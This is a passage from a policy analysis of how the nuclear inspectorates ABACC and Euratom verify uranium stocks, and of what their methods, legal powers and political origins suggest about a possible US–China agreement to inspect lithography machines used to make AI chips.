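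A bigger plant is harder to check. With 100 times as much uranium and the same percentage errors, the combined error rises to 30 kg and the alarm threshold to 90 kg. An operator could remove a full significant quantity without setting off the alarm. Inspectors can reduce the problem by drawing up balances more often, so that each covers less uranium, and by watching for gaps that are always in the same direction. A loss of 0.2 kg every year at the small plant would reach 2 kg after ten years, while the random error would grow only to about 0.9 kg. That pattern would justify a closer look, but it would not prove theft, because a badly calibrated scale could also produce it.

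Lithography machines would be much easier to account for than uranium. If a fab began the year with 40 machines, received six and scrapped two, inspectors should find 44. If they found 43, measurement error could not explain the difference. The nuclear calculation was designed for a substance that operators can remove a little at a time, and most of its mathematics would be unnecessary for machines the size of a bus. But a count, like the material balance, would cover only what the operator had declared.

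### Catching what the balance misses

An operator could bring in undeclared natural uranium, enrich it between visits and take the product away. The declared stock would be untouched, so the balance would still come out at zero. To catch this, inspectors have to visit the plant unannounced.

ABACC carried out 17 unannounced inspections in 2024. Another 47 were either interim inspections, held between annual stocktakings, or visits at short notice. Inspectors at Brazil's centrifuge plants sample uranium hexafluoride from the process lines and cylinders on both routine and unannounced visits, to check that the enrichment matches the design, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Inspection innovation*. Under the approach that the main countries with centrifuge plants worked out in the early 1980s, an operator has two hours to let inspectors into the centrifuge hall, which is too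 little time to rebuild the pipework and remove the evidence.

Cross-inspection makes surprise inspections harder, because ABACC has to send an Argentine to Resende even if a Brazilian living nearby could reach the plant in an hour. In 2024 ABACC had inspectors available for about 1,200 days, which yielded 543 days of inspection. ABACC does not explain the difference, but travel and preparation probably account for much of it. American inspectors would have a longer journey to a fab in China, and would need visas that did not reveal their destination. Resident inspectors would be one solution.

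A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a sample much more precisely than a detector held against a cylinder. But uranium hexafluoride is difficult to transport to a laboratory because it reacts with moisture in the air and releases a toxic, corrosive gas. ABACC developed the ABACC-Cristallini method, in which alumina pellets absorb the uranium and hold it in a form that is safer to transport. Laboratories in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Belgium and France tested the method together with the IAEA, and the standards body ASTM International certified it. Even so, ABACC did not use it in a routine inspection of an enrichment plant until 2024, and was still working with the IAEA on approval for the IAEA's own routine use. Inspectors of lithography machines would need different instruments, perhaps to record how many wafers a machine had exposed. The US and Chinese governments would want to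 test these just as thoroughly before accepting readings that could be used to accuse them of cheating.

The laboratories need checking as well. ABACC's *Annual Technical Meeting* describes a meeting where experts compared results from laboratories around the world, including ABACC's own network, that had analysed identical samples. If one laboratory's results differ from the others', the problem is with its methods and is no reason to suspect a plant.

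In 2024 ABACC's inspectors took 49 samples of nuclear material and 56 environmental samples. To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, which a laboratory then checks for microscopic particles of uranium. Each particle has the enrichment of the material it came from. If an operator had briefly made highly enriched uranium and then returned the plant to normal, some particles would probably remain on the pipes and floors, and inspectors could find them without looking inside a centrifuge. A lithography machine that has printed forbidden chips leaves no known trace that is equally revealing. Its logs would show what it had done, but the operator controls them.

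Between visits, ABACC relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows the next inspector whether someone has opened a cylinder or a valve, although it does not prevent them from doing so. ABACC applied 1,265 seals in 2024. It owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras at plants in the two countries. At four nuclear power stations, ABACC and the IAEA also have systems that signal to their headquarters whether the equipment on site is working, so that technicians can repair a fault before inspectors lose track of the material. Such a signal would suit a fab because it can confirm that a camera is running without sending pictures out of the building.

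### The year's conclusion

At the end of the year the secretariat evaluates all this evidence and reaches a conclusion about both countries. In its report for 2024, ABACC found "no evidence of non-compliance" with the bilateral agreement. Marco Marzo, ABACC's secretary, went further in his foreword, writing that both countries had complied with all the agreement's terms. The first wording is safer because inspectors can establish that the records, measurements and samples agree, but they cannot show that nothing happened in a place they never visited.

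If the evidence is inconsistent, the 1991 agreement requires the secretariat to inform the commission at once, and the commission then calls on the government concerned to correct the problem. The commission has two members from each country and nobody to break a tie. ABACC has never had to announce that either country had diverted material, so nobody knows how this process would work in a real dispute.

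The totals for 2025, which ABACC has published in summary without inspector-days or design visits, look much like those for the year before.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 112 | 119 |
| Inspectors | 100 | 98 |
| Facilities under safeguards | 75 | 75 |
| Nuclear material, in significant quantities | 4,655 | 4,780 |
| ABACC's surveillance cameras | 47 | 45 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 49 | 45 |

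ABACC's report for 2024 gives inconsistent figures. It puts the number of facilities at 75 in one place and 76 in another, and the growth in inspection effort since 2023 at nearly 40% in the foreword and 60% in the summary. Both passages attribute the growth mainly to the transfer of used fuel from Brazil's Angra 2 reactor to dry storage, which required inspectors to be at the plant almost continuously for about six months. The transfer also partly explains why Brazil received about 70% of the inspector-days. ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes the agency's efforts to develop automatic monitoring for the transfer so that fewer inspectors would be needed. Such a system was already verifying transfers successfully at Argentina's Atucha I.

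Material is hard to inspect while it is being moved, because the seals have to come off and it is briefly out of its usual place. Inspectors under a lithography agreement would face the same difficulty whenever a fab installed, relocated or scrapped a machine. An installation can take months and involves many crates and visiting engineers. Inspectors might spend more time on the few machines in transit than on the hundreds already running.

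### How the IAEA fits in

Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA also inspects these plants. The agreement requires ABACC and the IAEA to coordinate and avoid unnecessary duplication, but they reach separate conclusions. The IAEA must take account of how effective the Common System is while still making independent measurements and observations.

ABACC and the IAEA usually inspect together. ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint visits, and both teams audit the operator's books with software that ABACC developed. ABACC has trained six of its inspectors alongside six from the IAEA in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende. According to Peixoto (2010), in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, unannounced inspections can be joint or separate. A joint visit interrupts the operator once instead of twice, and Peixoto lists less intrusion and fewer staff among the aims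 of the cooperation.

The agencies also share equipment, including cameras, seals, detectors and measuring systems, and plan and pay for some of it together. Both must be able to trust a shared device, so they certify jointly used cameras together, and have done so remotely at least once. Sharing saves money but makes the two agencies' conclusions less independent than they appear, because a faulty camera or a successful trick would mislead both. The IAEA's separate measurements reduce this risk but do not remove it.

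Maintaining the arrangement requires frequent meetings. ABACC and the IAEA held 28 technical meetings in 2024, some of them with the national authorities. Representatives of all four parties also meet every year in a Liaison Committee, most recently in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026, according to ABACC.

The IAEA's part in inspections helps protect outsiders against collusion between Argentina and Brazil. ABACC's commission and all its inspectors come from those two countries, so if they agreed to overlook each other's violations, ABACC might never report them. The IAEA has no interest in overlooking violations, and it can also reach a conclusion if ABACC's commission is deadlocked. The United States and China would have no comparable body for chips, because no international agency inspects fabs.

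### The missing additional protocol

Neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, although well over a hundred other states have. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, updated in early 2026, list the Quadripartite Agreement for Brazil but no protocol, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks governments' nuclear disarmament policies, urges Argentina to bring one into force. In a statement to the NPT review conference on 5 May 2026, Brazil (2026) called such protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and said that efforts to strengthen safeguards must take account of existing arrangements that provide credible assurance.

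Brazil has a reasonable point about declared plants, where two inspectorates check the same uranium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, gave this some weight in 2011, when it agreed to treat a regional system like ABACC as sufficient for sales of enrichment technology until the buyer adopts the Additional Protocol.

A second inspectorate adds little protection against a secret plant if both inspectorates start from the same declarations. Under the additional protocol, each country would also have to declare its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and the workshops that make centrifuges, and admit the IAEA to more places at short notice. ABACC can ask for a special inspection, but it needs some indication of where to look. Brazil cites the IAEA's consistent conclusion that nobody has diverted "declared nuclear material", but the IAEA extends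 that assurance to undeclared material only where an additional protocol is in force.

This gap would be more serious for lithography. Uranium safeguards can begin with the material and add the centrifuge workshops later, but an agreement that limited lithography machines would need access from the start to the factories that build and repair them. Those factories offer the best chance of noticing a machine that is missing from every fab's list.

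### Fuel for Brazil's submarine

Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine. The NPT allows this, since it bans nuclear explosives but not naval reactors. But inspectors cannot follow a submarine out to sea, and the navy does not want them to study its reactor. A government could therefore claim that uranium was in a submarine's reactor when it was somewhere else.

The IAEA's model agreement lets a state take such material out of safeguards while it is in a military use that the treaty does not prohibit. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement is somewhat stricter. It places the fuel under "special procedures", which the country must agree with the IAEA, and requires normal safeguards to resume once the fuel leaves naval use. It does not specify what the procedures should contain, and there was no earlier case to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion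 and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) discusses Canada's submarine programme alongside Brazil's, but Canada cancelled its plans in 1989.

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks, according to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024). It later told the other members of the NPT that it had submitted a first proposal in May 2022 (Brazil, 2022). In November 2025 the Japanese delegate told the IAEA's board that the technical discussions had accelerated and that the IAEA was regularly verifying design information (Shimizu, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2025). The parties were still developing the procedures in May 2026. They are probably under little pressure to finish, because the submarine is late. It was 13 years behind schedule and the navy needed another $194 million a year, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed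 to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026).

Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, considers the practice dangerous. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026), he argues that the naval programmes of Australia, Brazil and South Korea will exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards. Brazil replies that its submarine will carry conventional weapons, run on low-enriched uranium and pose no proliferation risk. Low-enriched fuel is safer than the weapon-grade fuel that American submarines use, but some risk remains, because enriching uranium to just under 20% takes about 90% of the separative work needed to reach weapon grade. Much of that risk depends on how often inspectors can confirm the amount of fuel before it enters the submarine and after it comes out.

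Argentina and Brazil agreed to Article 13 in 1991, when the submarine was a distant prospect, and could leave the details for later without delaying the inspection of everything else. The United States and China could not postpone those details so easily. Both already make chips for their armed forces, and some of the fabs involved may use the machines the agreement would count. If the agreement exempted military fabs and left the procedures for later, either side could move machines into them from the first day.

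## How does Euratom inspect its own member states?

European Commission inspectors have checked civil nuclear material in France since 1960, under the same Euratom treaty that they apply in Germany. The treaty has exempted military material from the start because France, one of the founding members, wanted nuclear weapons. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed it in Rome in March 1957, and France exploded its first nuclear device less than three years later.

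### Why the founders accepted inspection

The treaty gives economic reasons for creating Euratom. Article 1 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the Community the task of raising living standards by helping nuclear industries grow quickly. According to NTI, the founders also wanted a common market in nuclear goods and a secure supply of fuel. The six founding countries had already pooled their coal and steel industries under a shared authority. The Suez crisis of 1956, which interrupted oil shipments, gave them another reason to do something similar for nuclear power.

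Distrust of West Germany was an important part of the politics behind the treaty, though the text does not mention it. In 1954, as a condition of rearming within NATO, West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. France wanted to be sure that a revived German nuclear industry would keep that promise, while the Germans disliked being singled out. A common inspectorate suited both because its officials would visit French plants as well as German ones.

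Jean Monnet, the French official who had inspired the coal and steel community, wanted every member of Euratom to renounce nuclear weapons, but the French government would not agree. In July 1956 the prime minister, Guy Mollet, assured the National Assembly that Euratom would leave France free to build a bomb. The treaty therefore does not ban any member from having nuclear weapons, and its drafters had to find something else for inspectors to check.

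The United States offered a further incentive. It had most of the West's enriched uranium and preferred to supply a European organisation rather than negotiate with each country separately. In a 1958 agreement, it promised Euratom fuel and help with building reactors, and accepted Euratom's inspections in place of its own. Inspection was therefore part of a package from which each member expected fuel and trade. France and West Germany would probably have been much less willing to accept a treaty that offered only inspection.

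### Checking what the user has declared

Under Article 77, the Commission must satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". Under the NPT, inspectors instead check whether a state without nuclear weapons has turned material into a bomb or could have done so.

The two tests can give different results. If a company declares that a batch of uranium is for a power station and then sends it to a research reactor without telling anyone, the company has departed from its declaration to Euratom, but the state has not broken its promise under the NPT, because nobody has made a weapon. If a French company declares a batch for military use, Euratom has no objection, provided that the material goes where the company said it would. Article 84 forbids the Commission to discriminate between materials according to their intended use.

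Germany and the other members without nuclear weapons have to pass both tests because they also belong to the NPT, while France has to pass only Euratom's. This lets one treaty cover a nuclear-armed state and its unarmed neighbours without declaring some members more trustworthy than others.

Article 77 also makes the Commission enforce conditions set by suppliers outside the Community. These conditions can restrict a French company more than the treaty does. For example, a country that exports uranium may require that the uranium stay in peaceful use, and this obligation follows the material from plant to plant. If an operator mixes 100 kg of uranium under such an obligation with 300 kg of unrestricted uranium, a quarter of everything that comes out, including the waste, carries the obligation.

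By analogy, a chipmaker could declare where each lithography machine is and what it prints, and inspectors could check both. The two governments would not first have to agree on which chips are dangerous. But declaring production does not limit it. A fab that declared a million AI chips a year and made a million would pass inspection, so the governments would have to write any cap into the agreement separately.

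### Access to plants

The Commission recruits the inspectors itself. Article 81 requires it to consult a member state's government before sending an inspector there for the first time, and that consultation covers all of the inspector's later visits. Inspectors then have access "at all times" to all the places, data and people they need in order to check the material. The government may send officials along, but they must not delay the inspection.

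If someone refuses to let the inspectors in, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union, who must decide within three days whether to order the inspection. If that would take too long, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the Court's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access.

A three-day wait for a judge's decision is long at an enrichment plant, where the rules for centrifuge halls give an operator only two hours to admit inspectors. The delay would matter less for a count of lithography machines. An EUV machine weighs more than 100 tonnes and takes weeks to dismantle, so a fab could hardly remove one in three days. Its operator could, however, alter the machine's logs in an afternoon.

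The IAEA has no court it can turn to in this way. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, attributes the Commission's "extraordinary legal powers" to the supranational character of European integration. Kilb worked for Euratom and may be inclined to favor it, but the treaty's text supports the description.

### Where the symmetry ends

Article 84 exempts material "intended to meet defence requirements" from inspection once it is undergoing special processing for that purpose, or once the armed forces have placed it in a military establishment under an operational plan. On this wording, uranium intended for a weapon remains subject to inspection until that processing begins.

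The current rules are more generous to France. They appear in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced a regulation from 2005. Article 39 exempts the material, plants and parts of plants that France has assigned to defence. The Commission and the French government agree how far the rules apply to material and plants that France might assign to defence later.

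The regulation covers two kinds of plant that handle both civil and military material. The first kind alternates between running only on civil material and running on material that may go to defence. Its operator must still declare the plant's design to the Commission. The second kind handles both at once, and its operator must also declare the design but can leave out details for reasons of national security. Both operators must account for all the civil material in the plant.

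The regulation also exempts France from some duties that apply in every other member state. One is to submit a description of each nuclear site every year, including buildings that contain no nuclear material. This requirement comes from the members' additional protocol with the IAEA.

Euratom therefore treats its member states equally only in how it inspects civil material. Its inspectors can determine whether a French company has misused civil uranium, but not how many warheads France has or whether it is making more, and France has made no promise to Euratom to limit them. The French case is good evidence that a nuclear power can tolerate foreign inspectors in sensitive plants for decades, but it is no evidence that such a power would let them verify a limit on its military strength, which is closer to what an agreement on AI chips would require.

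The arrangement for mixed plants would also be difficult to copy. Inspectors can follow civil uranium through a building it shares with military uranium, but a single lithography machine can print both commercial and military processors, so it has no civil part to follow. It would probably be better to count every machine, including those in military fabs, and to exempt military chip designs from inspection so that inspectors don't learn what those fabs print.

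### Declarations and inspections in practice

Euratom's rules apply directly to companies, so an operator reports to the European Commission in Luxembourg without waiting for its government to pass a law or forward the figures. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes this supervision as an exclusive competence of the Community, meaning that member states have handed the task over completely.

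The new regulation took effect in July 2025. It sets a timetable that begins before a plant exists.

| What the operator reports | When |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design of a major new plant | As soon as the main design options are settled |
| Full technical description | At least 200 days before nuclear material first arrives |
| Changes to the layout or to access routes | At least 20 days before work starts |
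| Plan for the stocktaking | At least 40 days before it begins |
| Changes in stock | Every month, within 15 days of the month's end |
| Larger imports of nuclear material | At least five working days before unpacking |

After reading the plant's technical description and consulting the operator and the government, the Commission issues a decision for that plant. The decision sets where the operator will measure material, how cameras and seals will be used, and how often the operator will take stock. It also lists the plant's "essential equipment". A plant counts as decommissioned only when someone has verified that all the material is gone and that this equipment has been removed or made unusable.

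Several of these rules would suit lithography machines better than uranium accounting would. Advance notice would let inspectors watch a new machine being unpacked and record its serial number before it entered a clean room. Inspectors could wait to count a machine as scrapped until they had seen that it no longer worked. The regulation also requires brokers to keep records of their nuclear deals for at least five years after a contract expires. A similar rule for dealers in second-hand chipmaking equipment would help inspectors trace machines.

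To avoid burying small users in paperwork, Euratom measures material in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

The formula expresses enrichment as a fraction, so 4% is 0.04. One effective kilogram equals 625 kg of uranium at 4% enrichment, but only about 1.2 kg at 90%. A laboratory that holds one effective kilogram or less has lighter duties than a fuel factory. European Commission (2025) lists a lighter burden on small users as one of the new regulation's aims. Negotiators could similarly weight an EUV machine more heavily than an immersion machine, though the two governments would have to agree on a formula.

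Euratom has far more to inspect than ABACC. In the 1960s it covered about 140 installations and 29 mines. By 2017, when Britain was still a member, it was monitoring around 700 installations and more than 1,500 small holders of nuclear material, and checking about 9,000 accounting declarations a year. Its inspectors made 1,167 visits in 2016, almost a tenth of them unannounced. The installations they visited held 99.99% of the material, and they made about 60% of their inspections jointly with the IAEA.

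Euratom had just over 130 inspectors for this work, who each did about nine inspections on average. ABACC has nearly 100 inspectors for 75 facilities, but calls them up for only a few days a year. Euratom's inspectors are permanent officials with security clearance, and in 2017 almost 60% had been doing the job for more than 15 years. They come from many member states and every government has accredited them, so the Commission can send a German inspector to a French plant without asking France for approval again. An official who expects to stay in the inspectorate until retirement also has less opportunity to use a company's secrets than an engineer who goes back to work for a competitor.

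Some plants need more than visits from inspectors. The Joint Research Centre's *Nuclear safeguards and non-proliferation* describes how the Commission's own scientists train the inspectors and develop instruments for them. The Centre also runs a laboratory inside the reprocessing complex at La Hague, in Normandy, where the operator separates plutonium from used fuel, so analysts can measure samples without sending plutonium across Europe. This is more intrusive than anything ABACC has, because an outside body runs a laboratory inside one of the most sensitive plants of a nuclear-armed state.

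The rules do become outdated, however. The Commission issued accounting regulations in 1959, 1976, 2005 and 2025. A 2022 evaluation found that the 2005 version had worked but had gradually become less effective, mostly because nuclear and information technology had advanced. The Commission then took about a year and a half to turn a proposal into a new regulation, and some of the new reporting forms will not apply until October 2028. Chipmaking changes much faster. The Commission could rewrite the details with the approval of the member states' ministers, without amending the treaty. An agreement on lithography would need an equally simple way to add new types of machine.

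### Penalties for companies

Article 83 gives the Commission four sanctions against a company that breaks the rules, in order of severity:

- a warning
- the loss of benefits such as financial or technical help
- up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the national government choose together
- the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The last of these sanctions is less drastic in law than it sounds, because under another chapter of the treaty the Community formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that its inspectors safeguard, and companies have only the right to use them. If a company appeals to the Court of Justice, the sanction is suspended unless the Court orders otherwise.

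In 1990 the Commission used the third sanction against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany. The company had shipped containers to the United States as empty when some still held low-enriched uranium. Although nobody suspected it of helping to build a bomb, the Commission put it under outside administration for four months, because a company that could lose track of uranium by accident could also divert it deliberately. The company challenged the decision, and the Court rejected its case in 1993.

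Under Article 82, the Commission can also direct a member state's government to end an infringement by a set date. If the state fails to do so, the Commission or any other member can take it directly to the Court. In 2004 the Commission issued such a directive to Britain, a nuclear-weapon state that was then a member, telling it to produce a plan for dealing with a storage pond at Sellafield, in north-west England. Used fuel had lain in the pond for decades, and high radiation and cloudy water kept inspectors from verifying it.

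Both cases concerned poor bookkeeping or neglect, and in both the government was willing to cooperate. Euratom has never had to prove that a member state was deliberately hiding material. If a large member state hid material and ignored the Court, the Commission would have no force of its own to compel it. The sanctions in Article 83 apply only to people and companies, and national authorities have to enforce them.

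### What replaced Euratom in Britain

Britain joined Euratom and the European Community in 1973. In 1978 it became the first nuclear-weapon state with a voluntary offer agreement in force. As *BREXATOM* (2019) explains, the agreement was between Britain, Euratom and the IAEA, and allowed exclusions "for national security reasons only".

Euratom sent inspectors to Britain and also ran its national accounting system. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018), the Commission's safeguards directorate collected the operators' figures and reported them to the IAEA. When Britain decided to leave the European Union and Euratom, it had to build its own system. It had almost four years to do so, from giving notice in March 2017 to the end of the transition period in December 2020.

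The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which already licensed British nuclear sites, took over the work. A new agreement between Britain and the IAEA replaced the three-way one. The IAEA inspects only a small part of the industry. The Office's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* (2025) records 31 IAEA inspections, all at four facilities on two sites.

Before Britain left Euratom, officials from other European countries inspected every civil nuclear site in Britain. Now only British inspectors visit most of those sites. Britain's nuclear accounts may well be as accurate as before. The change has caused little alarm, because Britain already has nuclear weapons and its neighbours do not expect it to divert material from its own power stations. If China or the United States left a lithography agreement and put its own regulator in charge, the other would learn almost nothing from the regulator's reports,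 and the departing country would keep all its machines. A long notice period, with inspections continuing throughout, would at least give the other side time to respond.

### Courts, money and shared law

The United States and China have no common court, budget or body of law. Of these, a shared budget is probably the easiest to do without. The European Union pays Euratom's inspectors, and the Commission reimburses operators for special services at cost. The two governments could split such expenses, although Congress would have to approve the American share each year.

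Shared law is harder to replace. The Commission's regulation binds a fuel company in Spain or Sweden directly. A US–China agreement would bind the two governments, and each would have to use its own law to make companies open their fabs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for international inspections, is a precedent. Under the 1998 US law implementing it, the government must obtain a warrant if a company refuses to admit the inspectors. China's government could simply instruct its chipmakers to cooperate. Inspectors might well get in under both systems, but each government would control the procedure on its own territory, and the other would suspect it of using delays to hide something.

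The Court of Justice matters most when a company defies the inspectors and its government wants it to obey. The United States and China would worry more about a government helping its companies cheat, and a court would be less useful then, even in Europe. France still has strong reasons to obey a ruling against it, because defiance would endanger its standing in the European Union, on which much of its trade and law depends. The United States and China would have to build a comparable incentive into their agreement, for example by letting each side suspend its own obligations if the other refused an inspection for more than a few days.

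## Do the United States and China meet the conditions these systems grew from?

In 2014 two of ABACC's directors, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina, told Dunlap what founding the agency had required. The two countries needed compatible technical systems, their governments and armed forces needed some confidence in each other, and both had to be willing to accept a strict inspectorate. Historians add that neither country had a nuclear weapon, that they had already settled their dispute over the river dams, and that both resented the NPT. Luers's *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone* describes them as united in opposition to the treaty and planning to enter the global system "as one front".

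The United States and China look like poor candidates by this list. But ABACC is a single case, and some of these conditions may not have mattered much. Places that failed to build a similar body help to show which conditions mattered.

### Rivals that never built an ABACC

Dunlap thinks the politics are unfavourable in the Middle East, the Korean Peninsula and South Asia. He blames a nuclear imbalance in the first two, since Israel and North Korea have weapons while Iran and South Korea do not. He is a little more hopeful about India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, and expects the hardest part there to be getting both governments to want inspections.

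Every January since 1992, even during periods of armed conflict, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites under an agreement not to attack them. Neither side may check the other's list, and the exchanges have not led to inspections. Both countries also refused to join the NPT, which India considers discriminatory, but this shared grievance was not enough to bring about inspections. Both want uranium and plutonium for their bombs, and neither has made a promise that an inspector could verify.

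The two Koreas came closer to mutual inspections. In January 1992, a month after Argentina and Brazil signed the Quadripartite Agreement, North and South Korea signed a declaration renouncing nuclear weapons and enrichment plants. They set up a joint commission to arrange inspections, but it never agreed on the rules. South Korea wanted to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, and North Korea wanted access to American bases in the South. No inspection took place, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The imbalance Dunlap describes is therefore partly a result of the failure to start inspections. ABACC has had a cooperation agreement with South Korea's safeguards institute since 2006, but the South has no partner in the North with which to apply what it learns.

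Peixoto believed parts of ABACC's system could work even in the Middle East, while Fernández doubted that it would become established anywhere outside South America. Iran and Israel meet none of the six conditions. Israel has bombed Iran's nuclear sites, so Iranian officials would also see any list they handed over as a list of targets.

| | Argentina and Brazil, 1990 | India and Pakistan | The two Koreas, 1992 | Iran and Israel |
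|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible technical systems | Nearly | Possible | No | No |
| Confidence in each other | Growing | Weak | Weak | None |
| Willing to accept mutual inspection | Yes | No | Only in principle | No |
| Neither had the weapon | Yes | No, both do | Probably | No, Israel does |
| Shared resentment of the NPT | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Main dispute settled | Yes | No | No | No |

These ratings are rough, and four pairs are too few to isolate the effects of six conditions. Argentina and Brazil differ most clearly from the other pairs in their confidence, their willingness to accept inspection and the settlement of their main dispute. Willingness explains little because it is almost the same as the outcome.

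Confidence may have been partly an effect of ABACC. Dunlap reports it as a condition for founding the agency, but also writes that the agency provided the trust the two countries needed to join the NPT. It is similarly unclear whether the technical systems came before the political decision. Peixoto said that compatible systems had to exist before that decision was possible, but the presidents announced the new organisation while their experts were still drafting the rules.

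The dams settlement is a better candidate for a cause, because it came 12 years before ABACC and had nothing to do with inspectors. Euratom also followed a settlement. France and West Germany settled their dispute over the Saar, a coal-mining region on their border, in October 1956 and signed the Euratom treaty five months later. Euratom began without some of the other conditions. France was already working towards a bomb, the NPT did not yet exist, and the Commission wrote the common accounting rules only after the treaty was in force. But these are only two cases, and better relations may have produced both the settlements and the inspections.

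### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI but did not start a regular series of talks. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw a selfish reason to take part, because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

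The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in New York in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The American side proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

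A few days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In the American text, the dialogue is called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the next exchange is due "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November 2026". Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit overall.

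It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In September Bessent said that senior officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a session since. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither side had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

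Accounts of what the leaders agreed about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November differ:

- Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese summary does not mention military AI.
- Trump told NBC that both sides favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
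- Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, which covers only the launch of a "major military operation".

Bessent's first version would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while his second might not. The governments do not seem to have published a joint text that would settle the question. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

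Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November twelve Chinese and Western authors published a joint paper on how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad aims into specific, verifiable claims. They distinguish approaches that rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure, and suggest that the two countries develop verification methods together so that both can trust them. They also caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

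| 2026 | Result | Nearest South American step |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Agreement to hold talks | Brazil's proposal for nuclear talks in 1979 |
| September, New York and Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel | The nuclear cooperation agreement of 1980 |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | A reported understanding on military AI | The Iguaçu declaration of 1985 |
| 24 November | A joint paper by researchers | Contacts between nuclear experts in the 1970s |

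This comparison puts the United States and China somewhere between where Argentina and Brazil were in 1980 and in 1985, but it overstates their progress. Argentina and Brazil signed a declaration at Iguaçu and created a working group on nuclear technology. The American and Chinese announcements concern the use and risks of AI rather than lithography machines, and none provides for access to chip plants.

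### How the two countries compare

Technical compatibility would be the easiest condition to meet. Chipmakers in both countries use immersion machines from the same few suppliers, chiefly ASML, and engineers from rival companies would agree on what a given machine was. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that in their AI dialogue the two sides must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Negotiators would need much less time to define a lithography machine, but they would need each government to keep a national register of its machines, just as Argentina and Brazil had national nuclear accounts before they had a common system.

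The two governments have some political confidence in each other. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent says he wants a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and Xi uses almost the same words. But the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also points to accusations of AI theft, which would matter a great deal to a company asked to let a rival's engineers into its fab.

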